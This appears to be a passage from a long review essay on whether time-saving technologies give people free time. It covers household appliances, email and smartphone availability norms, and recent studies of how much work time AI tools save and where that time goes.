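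Other economists argue that appliances did give women time back, and that many women used it for paid work. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) models households choosing whether to buy the new machines and whether the wife takes a job, and concludes that the machines help to explain why more married women took jobs. Adamopoulou and colleagues support this view with figures showing that the time the average household spent on cooking, laundry and cleaning fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975.

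Ramey objects that total housework barely changed in the period before 1965, when appliances were spreading fastest, because men did more of it as women did less. The fall from 58 hours a week to 18 doesn't show that a housewife gained 40 free hours, since it covers only three chores and leaves out shopping and childcare, which took up more time than before. The fall may still help explain why women could take jobs, if cooking and laundry were harder to fit around working hours than errands were.

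Cowan takes a position between these two. In Invention & Technology, she argues that most women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances let them do so without wrecking their health. Wives with full-time jobs still did about 35 hours of housework a week. Vaccines and antibiotics helped too, since mothers used to have to spend a month nursing a child with measles.

The growth of the service economy is another possible explanation for the rise in women's paid work. In *Gendered Change*, Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo (2024) model how work moved from factories to services and how families began to buy services they had once provided for themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that these shifts account for a quarter of the rise in women's paid hours between 1950 and 2019. That leaves three quarters of the rise to other causes, which could include appliances.

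Researchers have also compared households with and without appliances. Ramey reports that Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman found no link, in Australian data from 1997, between the appliances a household owned and the time it spent on housework. In Wilson's data, electricity and plumbing also made almost no difference to that time, though the margin of error was about three and a half hours either way. Such comparisons can miss a real time saving, because the families with the most washing have the most reason to buy a machine.

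Figures for hours of housework can also miss differences in what people get for their time. In a 1943 study of small towns in Mississippi, black and white housewives both did around 53 hours of housework a week, though most of the black families had no water supply in the house. A woman who has to carry water may work as long as one with running water and still end up with fewer clean clothes.

### Cleanliness and health

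Some of the extra cleaning probably kept people healthier. Mokyr (2000) argues in *Why was there more Work for Mother?* that housework increased because people learned how dirt and diet affect disease. Nineteenth-century reformers used statistics to connect filth with illness, and in the 1850s John Snow and William Budd discovered that water spreads cholera and typhoid. Germ theory and nutrition research later gave families more reasons to scrub floors and cook fresh vegetables. A mother could set herself a higher standard than her own mother had, even if she cared no more about her children's health, because she believed the extra work would help.

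In Mokyr's model, a housewife keeps working until another hour of housework is worth the same to her as another hour of leisure. In simpler notation, this means

*b* × *h* × *v* + *d* = *l*

where *h* is the effect of another hour of housework on the family's health and *v* is how much she values that health. The term *b* is the share of the effect that she knows about and believes in. The direct pleasure or displeasure of doing the work is *d*, which is negative for an unpleasant chore, and *l* is the value of another hour of leisure.

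If *b* is zero, she sees no health benefit in cleaning. As *b* rises towards 1, housework becomes more valuable to her, and she gives up leisure until the two sides balance again. A machine may also lead her to do more housework, because it makes the work less unpleasant and so brings *d* closer to zero.

The housewife can also overestimate what cleaning does for her family, which is the case when *b* is above 1. She then gives up more leisure than the cleaning is worth, and may even harm her family's health by neglecting things that matter more. Mokyr thinks this may have happened, because people tend to give too much weight to vivid warnings, and reformers described germs vividly. Wives also did most of the extra work, whoever in the family wanted the cleaner home, so a higher standard could have been good for the family without being good for the housewife.

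It is difficult to say how much the extra hours improved health. Many childhood diseases became rarer or less deadly during the twentieth century, but vaccines, antibiotics and vitamin supplements contributed a great deal to that. Mokyr's argument gives a good reason for some of the work, but not all of it.

### Separating appliances from other causes

Families chose when to buy appliances, and other things that affect housework, such as family size, were changing at the same time. Ramey finds that changes in the number and ages of children, together with better education, could account for the whole six-hour fall in housewives' work between 1900 and 1965. If so, appliances produced no net saving, though they may still have saved time that higher standards and the loss of servants then used up.

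Rising wages made an hour of housework more costly in lost earnings, but they also paid for bigger houses and more clothes, which added to the housework. By Ramey's measure, wages rose about sixtyfold relative to appliance prices between 1900 and 2005, yet people as a whole divided their hours between paid work and housework in much the same proportion. In the substitution model, this happens when the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is close to 1. Ramey estimates it at 0.8 but treats that figure as merely suggestive because of problems with the data.

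Changes in gender roles are harder to explain by appliances. Labour-saving machines should reduce housework for everyone, but men did thirteen hours more of it a week in 2005 than in 1900. By then husbands had shorter working weeks and more wives had jobs, so couples had reasons to divide housework differently whatever appliances they owned.

Even where appliances clearly mattered, they could be both a cause and an effect of changes in the household. Cowan points out that a shortage of servants gave families a reason to buy machines, and that having machines gave them less reason to hire servants. Similarly, a mother who felt pressure to spend more time with her children might buy a washing machine to free up that time.

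Standards had begun to rise before most homes had electricity. Mokyr dates a sharp increase in the perceived value of housework to the last third of the nineteenth century. Families would probably have wanted cleaner homes in the 1920s even without electric washers, although they might not have been able to keep them as clean. At the speeds in the farm laundry study, the laundry that took a housewife 6.2 hours in 1964 would have taken more than 21 hours by hand. Few women would have washed that much without a machine, so most of the 15-hour difference was not free time she could have kept.

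## Did email and smartphones raise the availability expected of people?

Email made it much quicker to ask other people for things. A manager can email a question to ten colleagues in the time one phone call used to take, and each of them has to read it, work out what it requires and answer. Households that bought a washing machine saved time and did the extra laundry themselves, but with email the sender saves time and the recipients get much of the extra work. When senders ask for more because asking is quicker, this can change what is expected of everyone else.

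Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, cite estimates that employees spend more than two hours a day on over 100 emails, and that a third of all messages contain a request for action. They also found, in 2017 survey data on 1,515 American employees, that 51 percent sent or answered work email outside normal working hours.

These figures can't show whether people also came to expect faster replies, because the number of emails could double without changing how long people were willing to wait for a reply.

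### How flexibility became an obligation

The BlackBerry, a pocket device for reading and sending email, let researchers watch an availability norm form. Its maker aimed it first at professionals in fields such as law, banking and consulting, and announced in November 2004 that it had two million users. In *CrackBerries*, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates reported early results from 69 interviews about such devices. They interviewed all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, 22 people at a law firm with 270 lawyers, 12 other investment professionals and 8 spouses.

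Most users liked the device. They said it reduced their stress and gave them more control, because they could catch problems early without being at their desks. They also said they expected other people to read their messages within hours and felt growing pressure to be reachable themselves. However, they didn't think their own use of the device contributed to that pressure.

Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013) argue in *The Autonomy Paradox*, a qualitative field study of professionals with mobile email, that the users created the pressure together. Suppose the consultant gets a phone with email. On Friday she leaves work at four to watch her daughter play football, because she can check for a client's message from the side of the pitch. The message comes at six and she answers it. So far she has gained, since without the phone she would have stayed in the office.

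The client has now learned that she answers on Friday evenings, and sends the next question on Saturday. She answers that too, because it takes two minutes and saves trouble on Monday. A colleague who was copied in sees her reply and starts answering his own clients at weekends. A few months later, the client is surprised if she doesn't reply on a Saturday. Her silence now looks like a choice, which it didn't when nobody could reach her at weekends. Each reply was voluntary, but together they have made it hard for her to go a weekend without replying unless she explains why. An AI assistant that answers messages within seconds, even while its user is asleep, could raise clients' expectations in the same way.

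Mazmanian and colleagues call this the *autonomy paradox*. The professionals chose to work "anywhere/anytime" and ended up working "everywhere/all the time". They generally did not feel trapped. In a passage quoted in Kolb's (2013) blog post on *The Autonomy Paradox*, the researchers write that professionals framed their shrinking autonomy "not as an encroachment but as indispensable" to being flexible and accountable.

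Cavazotte, Lemos and Villadsen (2014), in *Corporate smart phones*, found a similar pattern when they interviewed staff at a Brazilian law firm that had given them smartphones. The staff complained about superiors' demands on their private lives, but many also asked for better connections. Someone who has to answer on Saturdays anyway is better off with a phone that works, so these requests don't necessarily show that the staff had come to want constant contact.

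When everyone in a study has the device, its effect is hard to separate from that of a demanding job. Mazmanian's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the BlackBerry* (2009), offers a more useful comparison. It follows the lawyers and travelling sales staff of one American footwear and clothing company from the arrival of the BlackBerry until more than three years later. The lawyers came to treat constant access as an obligation to one another, while the sales staff found that the BlackBerry gave them more autonomy and more personal time.

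Mazmanian attributes the difference partly to what each group thought clients, colleagues and superiors would expect, and partly to how well constant availability fitted their idea of their job. The device made a stricter norm possible for both groups, but only the lawyers developed one. She studied two groups in one company, so her thesis doesn't show how common either outcome is.

### Strain without longer hours

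In *E-mail as a Source and Symbol of Stress*, Barley, Meyerson and Grodal (2011) combined statistics with qualitative evidence and found that the more time people spent on email, the more overloaded they felt. They found no evidence that longer working hours explained even part of this link.

They also found that people who processed more email felt better able to cope. Both results can be true of the same person. An hour of email in the evening may add to the consultant's feeling that work never ends, but also spare her from worrying about what might be waiting in the morning. That would help explain why the BlackBerry users said checking their messages relieved stress, even though they felt more pressure to be available.

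Barley and colleagues conclude that email had become a symbol of overload, and that blaming it distracted people from other causes. An employee who blames her inbox may not notice that she has too many projects. It is also uncertain whether email causes overload or results from it, since people with too much work probably receive more email about it. Martin, Fuhrer and Poussing surveyed 1,372 employees for *E-mail overload* (2025) and linked email overload during working time to higher job stress and lower satisfaction with work and life.

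Employers' expectation that staff will monitor work email in their own time may cause strain even if no message arrives. *Killing me softly* argues that attention is limited and that this expectation, unlike a task, never ends. Someone who takes a report home can finish it and relax, but someone who might get an email never reaches that point. In the paper's example, an employee at dinner with a spouse can make small talk but not hold a deeper conversation, because the employee keeps checking the phone or wondering what is on it.

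The researchers first surveyed 108 working American adults repeatedly, so they could compare each person's answers over time. When people felt more strongly that they had to monitor email, they were more anxious, and their health and relationships were worse. In a second study of 138 couples, the researchers found the same pattern in full-time employees. The employees' partners also reported poorer health and less satisfaction with the relationship.

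Comparing the same people at different times rules out the possibility that anxious people end up in demanding firms. But a crisis at work could still make someone anxious and also make them think that their boss wants them to watch their email.

The researchers therefore compared employees' impressions with their managers' answers in 105 pairs, and concluded that the expectation was real as well as perceived. But such agreement doesn't mean that employees know how fast they have to reply. Suppose three managers would be happy with an answer within 4, 8 and 12 hours, and their employees think they have 1, 5 and 9. The employees' estimates are in the same order as their managers' answers, but each is three hours too short.

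### Expectations that rest on a mistake

Giurge and Bohns looked for this kind of error in eight preregistered experiments with 4,004 people. They randomly assigned participants to imagine either receiving or sending a work email. Both groups then rated how much the sender expected and wanted a quick reply, and how important a quick reply was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Receivers gave higher ratings than senders, an error that Giurge and Bohns call the *email urgency bias*.

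| Email | People in the whole study | Receivers' average | Senders' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, non-urgent, outside working hours | 739 | 3.64 | 2.63 |
| Imagined, non-urgent, evening | 251 | 4.01 | 3.19 |
| Imagined, urgent or non-urgent, weekend | 603 | 4.87 | 4.27 |
| Imagined, non-urgent, evening or working day | 411 | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| Imagined, non-urgent, evening only | 449 (about half saw this version) | 3.76 | 2.76 |

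Across the experiments, the gap was 0.54 standard deviations, which the researchers describe as medium to large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical receiver thinks a reply is more urgent than about 70 percent of senders do.

Giurge and Bohns attribute the error to the different positions of sender and receiver. A receiver may treat the message as a test of commitment and worry about looking lazy. The sender has just finished a task and is thinking about the email's content, and may even hope the answer doesn't come right away.

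The gap was about as large for urgent emails as for non-urgent ones, which surprised the researchers. The results for messages sent during the working day were less consistent. In one experiment, the gap did not clearly differ between day and evening. In another, it was 1 point in the evening and about 0.4 during the day, and in the last there was no daytime gap. The bias is best established for evenings and weekends, when a needless reply also takes up people's free time.

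Calling the gap a mistake by receivers assumes that senders know what they expect. In another experiment, Giurge and Bohns asked some participants to judge the exchange as neutral observers, and the observers' ratings fell between those of receivers and senders. They concluded that both sides are wrong, but that receivers are further off. Some senders may say they can wait and then feel annoyed when they have to.

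Most of the experiments also asked people to imagine an email from a colleague, and none measured how fast anyone replied. Giurge and Bohns did not test messages from a boss, but they suggest that a senior sender might either overlook the pressure on staff or feel more responsible for it.

The evidence on well-being is weaker than the evidence on the bias. In the first experiment, 739 public-sector employees in Spain thought about real emails from the previous few days. Those who believed that senders wanted faster answers also reported more stress and lower well-being. But the researchers measured stress and well-being before assigning people to be receivers or senders, so the assignment can't have caused the differences. In a supplementary experiment on emails sent during working hours, they measured stress and well-being afterwards, and the results supported the same link.

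The final experiment tested a remedy. Some participants read an email that ended with the sender saying the matter wasn't urgent and the receiver could deal with it when they had time. The instructions had already told everyone that the email wasn't urgent, so the only difference was that the sender said so too. For messages sent in the evening, the receivers' average fell from 3.82 to 2.97, while the senders' barely changed, from 2.89 to 2.82. The gap between them shrank from 0.93 to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant.

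The note did not significantly reduce the stress that people expected the email to cause. An exploratory analysis suggested that it helped indirectly, by making receivers think they could answer less quickly. The evidence that the note corrected this belief is stronger than the evidence that it reduced their stress.

An availability norm can thus rest partly on a mistake. If the consultant wrongly believes her client wants an answer on Saturday, and sends one every week, the client may start to rely on it. Her belief is then correct, although nobody wanted the arrangement at the start. The experiments were too short to test this, but it fits the pattern Mazmanian and colleagues describe.

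Such mistakes can last because people don't discuss them. In the early BlackBerry interviews, people at both firms agreed that using the device in face-to-face meetings was rude, but many did it anyway. The researchers found little evidence that the interviewees had told each other what they thought.

### What time diaries show

If phones have extended work into the rest of the day, time diaries should contain more work in the early morning and evening. In *Have mobile devices changed working patterns in the 21st century?*, Mullan and Wajcman compared British national diaries from 2000–01 and 2014–15. The iPhone reached Britain between the two surveys, and by 2015 two-thirds of British adults owned a smartphone.

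Mullan and Wajcman measured *work extension*, their term for periods of work at home that were separate from the main part of the working day. The first survey did not record where people were while they worked, so the researchers had to infer it. For example, they counted work after 6 p.m. if the person was at home immediately before and after it. To keep the comparison fair, they ignored the better location data in the second survey.

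The share of workers who recorded any work extension rose from 5.3 percent to 7.9 percent. The increase was statistically significant after adjusting for occupation, age, family and other differences, but it was small. Most of the workers who recorded work extension were managers and professionals.

Compared with similar people, these workers put in 79 more minutes per working day in 2000 and 65 more in 2015, so they were not simply moving an hour from the afternoon to the evening. Averaged across all workers, the extra time was roughly four minutes a day in 2000 and five in 2015. Even if mobile devices caused the whole increase, they added only about a minute to the average working day.

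Work extension was weakly associated with feeling rushed in both 2000 and 2015. After Mullan and Wajcman accounted for total working hours, the association was significant in 2015 but not in 2000, though it had been significant in 2000 before that adjustment. Working longer hours was associated with feeling rushed whether or not people were using a device, so the researchers found no sign that devices made working time more pressured.

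In an earlier study, *The mobile phone, perpetual contact and time pressure* (2009), Bittman, Brown and Wajcman retrieved call logs from people's handsets and asked them to keep a diary of their technology use. According to the British Sociological Association, 21 percent of the calls concerned work, and only 3 percent of those took place after 7 p.m. Mullan and Wajcman add that an evening call interrupted another activity and led to a period of work in only one of about 500 cases.

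Bittman and colleagues concluded that people had exaggerated the threat phones posed to home life. They found some evidence, though, that frequent phone use during working hours went with more intense work, at least among men. The study is dated because it covered calls rather than the constant email and messaging of a modern smartphone. A call interrupts the caller's own evening, which may make people hesitate. An email is easier to send at ten at night because it doesn't require both people to be free at once.

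Gershuny's *Busyness as the badge of honour for the new superordinate working class* starts from a similar mismatch between feelings and diaries in life in general. People feel busier than they used to, although diaries show no more work overall than before. The paper draws on the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued at the end of the nineteenth century that leisure was a mark of high status. As the title suggests, being busy may now be a mark of status too. An employee who mentions her Sunday emails may be both complaining and showing her importance.

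Gershuny and Oriel Sullivan later compared more recent British diaries. Sexton reports in *The idea that people are busier than ever is surprisingly untrue* that they said the speeding-up of life may be a "folk narrative" about social change. For example, average sleep had risen to eight and a half hours by 2015, although people commonly believe they sleep less than they used to.

*Work Effort in the UK* (2022) uses British diaries covering four decades to argue that work became more demanding in its timing, nature and composition. People can work the same total hours but at less convenient times or on harder tasks.

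The diaries contradict the idea that phones have filled most people's evenings with work, but people could still feel on call, which can take up attention without taking up much time. Mullan and Wajcman acknowledge that diaries miss quick phone checks, which they think probably have a substantial effect on how pressed for time people feel.

This helps to reconcile the 7.9 percent of British workers with the 51 percent of American employees who sent or answered email outside working hours. The countries and the questions differ. Someone who sends a one-line reply on a Sunday counts toward the American figure, but a British diary would probably not show them as having worked. The people studied also differ. Mazmanian and colleagues studied professions in which clients and coworkers can ask for a great deal, while the diaries also cover people whose work can't reach them at home.

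Rebound calculations miss the same thing that diaries do, because they count only hours. If the consultant finishes early on Friday but keeps her phone beside her all weekend, and no message comes, the calculation counts all the time she saved as kept, although she might reasonably feel that she kept only part of it.

### What can lower the expectation

One person can rarely change an availability norm. If the consultant turns off her phone on Saturdays, her client may decide that she is unreliable and expect the same service from somebody else. Senders are in a better position because they know whether a message can wait. Giurge and Bohns suggest that, besides adding a note, senders write emails whenever convenient but schedule them to arrive during working hours. Either approach depends on senders meaning what they say. If a manager writes "no rush" and then praises whoever answers first,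 staff will soon ignore the note.

Teams can also agree on times when members don't have to be available. Leslie Perlow, a professor at Harvard Business School, tried this at the Boston Consulting Group, where consultants were used to answering clients at all hours. In one experiment, each team member had one scheduled evening a week without work or messages, while colleagues covered for them. The team also met regularly to discuss how it was going.

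Consultants who took part reported more satisfaction with their jobs and work–life balance than those on other teams. Their ratings don't separate the effect of the free evening from that of the meetings, which gave people a reason to discuss their workload openly. The meetings may have been essential, because a consultant who takes an evening off alone has to guess what her colleagues think, while on these teams everyone knew the evening was hers and had agreed to cover for her.

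Some governments have introduced a legal *right to disconnect*, but they place the responsibility on different people. Since 2017, France has required companies with at least 50 employees to negotiate their own rules, or to write a policy if they can't reach an agreement. Portugal prohibits employers from contacting staff during their rest time except in an emergency. Australia instead allows employees to refuse to monitor, read or answer messages outside working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable.

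The urgency bias suggests a weakness in the Australian approach. An employee who wrongly thinks her boss wants an answer tonight has to decide whether to use her right to refuse, and many people in that position would probably just reply. A duty on the employer removes the need to guess, but it also stops messages that some employees, such as the travelling sales staff in Mazmanian's thesis, might prefer to receive.

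The effect of such laws is hard to measure by comparing firms with and without a policy, because firms that already respect their employees' evenings may be the most willing to adopt one. Australia's timetable allows a better comparison, because the right applied to larger employers from August 2024 and to small businesses only from August 2025. For that year, researchers could compare changes in the two groups. They would need to ask employees how quickly they think they have to reply, as well as how many hours they work, since the British diaries suggest that there may be little evening work for a law to reduce.

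## Where has the time saved by AI gone so far?

Most workers who use AI say it saves them time, typically an hour or two a week, but there is little sign so far that they work shorter weeks. In Denmark, payroll records show no change in users' hours, and most users say they spent the saved time on other tasks. Korean workers seem to have used some of it to work at a slower pace. Two American analyses link AI with longer workdays, though neither shows that AI caused them.

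### How much time workers say they save

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55 percent of workers in a March 2026 national survey said they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. The survey asked those who had used it at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it.

| Time saved in the past week | Share of users |
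|---|---|
| None, and AI added time | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

These answers measure how much faster the work went, not how much free time people gained. If the consultant now writes two reports in the ten hours that one used to take, she can truthfully say her assistant saved her ten hours, even though she works as many hours a week as before.

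The savings are also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Someone who saves a whole working day each week can take Friday off if their employer agrees, but ten minutes a day is much harder to turn into free time.

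The respondents had chosen to join online panels, and people who do that may use AI more than others. Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct for differences in how people use computers.

In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a report by the polling company Gallup (Kemp, 2026), workers who use AI frequently say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

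### A randomised trial of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI tool built into Microsoft's programs for email, video meetings and documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a random half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms got access to it. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, and each firm agreed to keep to the random assignment for six months. Microsoft's software recorded when workers read email, joined meetings and edited documents, so the researchers did not rely on workers' estimates of their own time.

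In the latest version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report that 80 percent of the workers with access to Copilot used it in the second half of the trial. These users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside their regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks people did.

A version from May 2025 put the saving on email at 3.6 hours, mainly because it used a narrower definition of a user. Many people who got Copilot rarely opened it, so the average saving for everyone offered it was only 1.3 hours. To estimate the effect on users, the researchers in effect divide this average by the extra share of people who became users because of the offer:

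saving per user = saving per person offered Copilot ÷ extra share who became users

The May version counted only people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The offer raised their share by about 36 percentage points, and dividing 1.3 hours by 0.36 gives a saving of 3.6 hours per regular user. A broader definition would increase the share and reduce the estimated saving per user. The narrow definition also credits regular users with any time that occasional users saved, so 3.6 hours is probably too high.

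The May version has more detail on email. Before the trial, people spent 11.7 hours a week on it. With Copilot, they replied to about as many conversations as before, so there was little direct rebound. This makes sense, because the number of emails a person has to answer depends mostly on what other people send. They didn't reply significantly faster either, so their colleagues had no obvious reason to expect quicker answers.

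Some of the time saved was in people's evenings and weekends. They had been spending 2.2 hours a week on email outside working hours, and being offered Copilot cut this by about 18 minutes. The other hour or so is harder to account for. People had more long stretches without email during the working day, but the software could not detect whether they were thinking, talking to a colleague or having coffee.

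Meetings did not get shorter, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. People might have saved time on each meeting and responded by using meetings for more of their work. Or they might have been unable to shorten meetings alone, since that requires everybody's agreement. The researchers favour the second explanation because the first should have changed the mix of meetings, and they saw little sign of that.

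The trial could have missed a small increase in written work because more than half of the participants didn't use Microsoft Word regularly, which makes the estimates for documents imprecise. Dillon and colleagues disclose that three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Random assignment limits how much this could have affected the results, and the finding that meetings didn't change does little to promote the product.

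Tasks may change more over a longer period, or when people have more control over what they do. MIT Sloan describes research on 187,000 software developers who used GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, in the two years after GitHub launched its AI coding tool. Developers with access to the tool did 12.4 percent more coding and 24.9 percent less project management. These figures describe the mix of activities, so they can't show whether the developers worked longer.

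### Other tasks or a slower pace

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers what they did with the time AI saved them. They surveyed people in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including teachers, accountants, office clerks and software developers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

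Eighty-five percent of users said they used the time they saved for other job tasks. About 30 percent said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure time. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people gave more than one answer.

These figures are shares of people, not of hours, so they don't amount to a rebound of 85%. Someone who saved three hours and spent ten minutes of that time on another task would count towards the 85%. The figures do suggest that indirect rebound, in which saved time goes to other tasks, is more common than direct rebound.

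Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks at workplaces that promoted chatbots, compared with 8 percent at workplaces that had not. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Time spent on such checks reduces the time saved and shouldn't count as rebound.

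Humlum and Vestergaard also checked whether users' hours had changed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They compared the change in users' hours with that of similar non-users up to December 2024, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups. The average effect on recorded hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2 percent, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. They found no change even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits.

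One or two hours saved is 2.5 to 5 percent of a 40-hour week. The researchers would have noticed if users had generally gone home that much earlier and their employers had recorded it. But payroll records miss most changes in salaried employees' hours, so the data can't rule out shorter or longer days.

The Korean evidence more strongly supports the idea that workers keep some of the time they save. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), two economists at the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. They asked about total hours at work and hours of actual work, excluding breaks and idle time. Workers also estimated how AI had changed the time each of their tasks took, and how much they now produced relative to an earlier output of 100.

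People who had used AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, although about half reported almost no change. Those who saved more time did not report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008, almost zero). The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

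The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. It would also have been zero if AI had raised everyone's output by 10 percent, regardless of how much time each person saved. Imprecise estimates of time and output would also push it towards zero.

The increase in leisure also looks too small to account for all the time saved. Suppose someone spends 40 hours a week at work and actually works for 36 of them. Saving 3.8 percent of those 36 hours would free about 82 minutes, but the increase in leisure, 1.3 percent of the 40 hours, would be only 31 minutes. On these assumptions, leisure at work would take up less than half of the saved time, and the rest could have gone to shorter days or to tasks the survey didn't cover.

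Still, workers seemed to value the time. Among people with the same change in output, those who saved 10 percent more time reported job satisfaction gains about 0.4 points larger, on a scale from −5 to 5. People who like AI may overstate both their time savings and their satisfaction, so the time saved may not be the cause. But a less hurried day can be a benefit even if nobody goes home early, and it would not show up in payroll hours or output.

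The Danish and Korean results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish researchers asked people what they did with the time they saved, while the Korean figure comes from the hours people reported. A clerk who does the same work at a slower pace might tell a Danish researcher that she had moved on to other tasks, because she took nothing she would call a break.

### Evidence of longer days

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours. The study used one-day diaries from 124,385 people outside the technology sector, collected by the American Time Use Survey between 2004 and 2023. The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so the researchers estimated each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

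The researchers then compared occupations a quarter of the way up the ranking with those three quarters of the way up. After ChatGPT's launch, this difference in exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. People in the more exposed occupations also had less leisure time, especially for relaxing, socialising or travelling. Over the whole period, exposure to AI in general was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about half that when they looked at changes within the same occupation.

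The increase was largest where workers had little bargaining power, for example because a few employers dominated local hiring in their occupation. It was also larger where firms faced strong competition for customers. Jiang and colleagues explain this with the two effects Becker described. If employers keep the gains from AI, or pass them on to customers through lower prices, workers still have a reason to work longer but don't get the extra income that would let them afford more time off.

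Monitoring may also have lengthened the workday. When the pandemic moved many jobs home in 2020, hours rose more in occupations with greater exposure to AI that directs or evaluates workers. Monitoring could have this effect even if AI didn't make anyone's work faster.

However, 3.75 hours is surprisingly large for a time when most workers did not use AI. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24 percent of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024, eight months after the diaries end. Suppose 35 percent of workers in the more exposed occupations used it in 2023, and 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If the extra hours came only from users, each would have had to work 15 more hours a week to produce an average difference of 3.75 hours between the two groups.

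More likely, non-users in exposed occupations also worked longer, or something else changed in those occupations, such as how firms organised office work after the pandemic. The sample also includes unemployed people, classified by their most recent job, so a fall in unemployment in exposed occupations would have raised average hours there even if nobody's working day got longer.

The other evidence comes from ActivTrak, which sells software that employers use to monitor staff and measure the effects of AI. Its *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) received wide press coverage in early November. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports a sample of 9,140 knowledge workers and also discusses Berkeley research on AI expanding people's responsibilities. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen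 AI-t használ* adds that the workers came from 467 companies and the data covered April to September 2026. AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 for non-users.

These figures are *workday spans*, the time between a person's first and last activity of the day. If someone starts at eight, stops at three to collect her children and sends one email at nine in the evening, her span is thirteen hours, although she worked for about seven. Moore (2026), *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'*, nevertheless described people in its headline as "working up to 90 minutes extra every day". An agent that edits files at night could lengthen the span further if the software attributed those edits to the user.

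AI users may also have had longer workdays before they used AI, so simply comparing them with non-users can be misleading. In Danish records, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users whose employers did not, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the whole difference predated ChatGPT.

ActivTrak's other figures are mixed. In another analysis, people who had built AI into their workflows had an average span of 6 hours 46 minutes, against 7 hours 5 minutes for people who used it for separate tasks. The company took this as a sign of real time savings. Its 2026 report on the state of the workplace found that AI users' time had risen by at least 27 percent in every category of work measured, with email up 104 percent. Yet the same report found that 80 percent of employees used AI and that the average workday had shrunk by 2 percent, from 8 hours 53 minutes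 to 8 hours 44 minutes.

Most employees are unlikely to have spent at least a quarter more time on everything while the average day got shorter. The categories may cover only a small part of the day, or the software may have started logging more of what people do. Either way, ActivTrak's figures are poor evidence about whether AI makes people work more.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Period | How researchers identified AI use | Measure of time | Result |
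|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | 2023–24 | Random access to Copilot | Software logs | About two fewer hours of email a week |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | To December 2024 | Workers' own reports | Payroll records | No change in hours |
| Suh and Oh | 2025 | Workers' own reports | Recall survey | 3.8% less working time |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2004–23 | Exposure of the occupation | Time diaries | 3.75 more hours a week |
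| Lazer and colleagues | Summer 2026 | Workers' own reports | Estimated saving | 33% of workers save an hour or more a week |
| ActivTrak | April–September 2026 | Software logs | Workday span | Up to 90 minutes longer a day |

Several of these results are compatible. Workers can save two hours on email, spend them on other tasks and go home at the usual time. A survey would then find a saving and payroll records would show no change, without either being wrong.

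The American diaries are harder to reconcile with the Danish records. Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at whole occupations, including people who never used a chatbot, and found that their 11 exposed occupations accounted for 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark both before and after ChatGPT. Unpaid work, which payroll records miss, could explain part of the difference, but the Copilot trial did record evening email and found that people did less of it. Danish workers may also have more bargaining power to refuse longer hours.

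The studies also cover different tools. The most careful ones tested the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, while the evidence from 2026 is mainly surveys and ActivTrak's logs. The agents of 2026 may save people more time than those chatbots did.

The Danish evidence gives some reason to doubt that larger time savings will shorten the working week by themselves. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and trained staff to use them, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. That could have meant an afternoon off every week, but recorded hours didn't fall among users who reported large benefits.

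All of these studies focus on paid work. An assistant that plans the week's meals or fills in school forms might have a different effect, because no employer decides what happens to the time it saves. But the history of household appliances is a reason not to assume that this time will be free.

### What comparisons with non-users miss

The Copilot trial and the Danish study both estimate the effect of AI by comparing users with non-users. This works well if AI affects only the people who use it. But if a manager sees what some staff can do with an assistant and starts to expect more from everyone, the non-users' work changes too, so it no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

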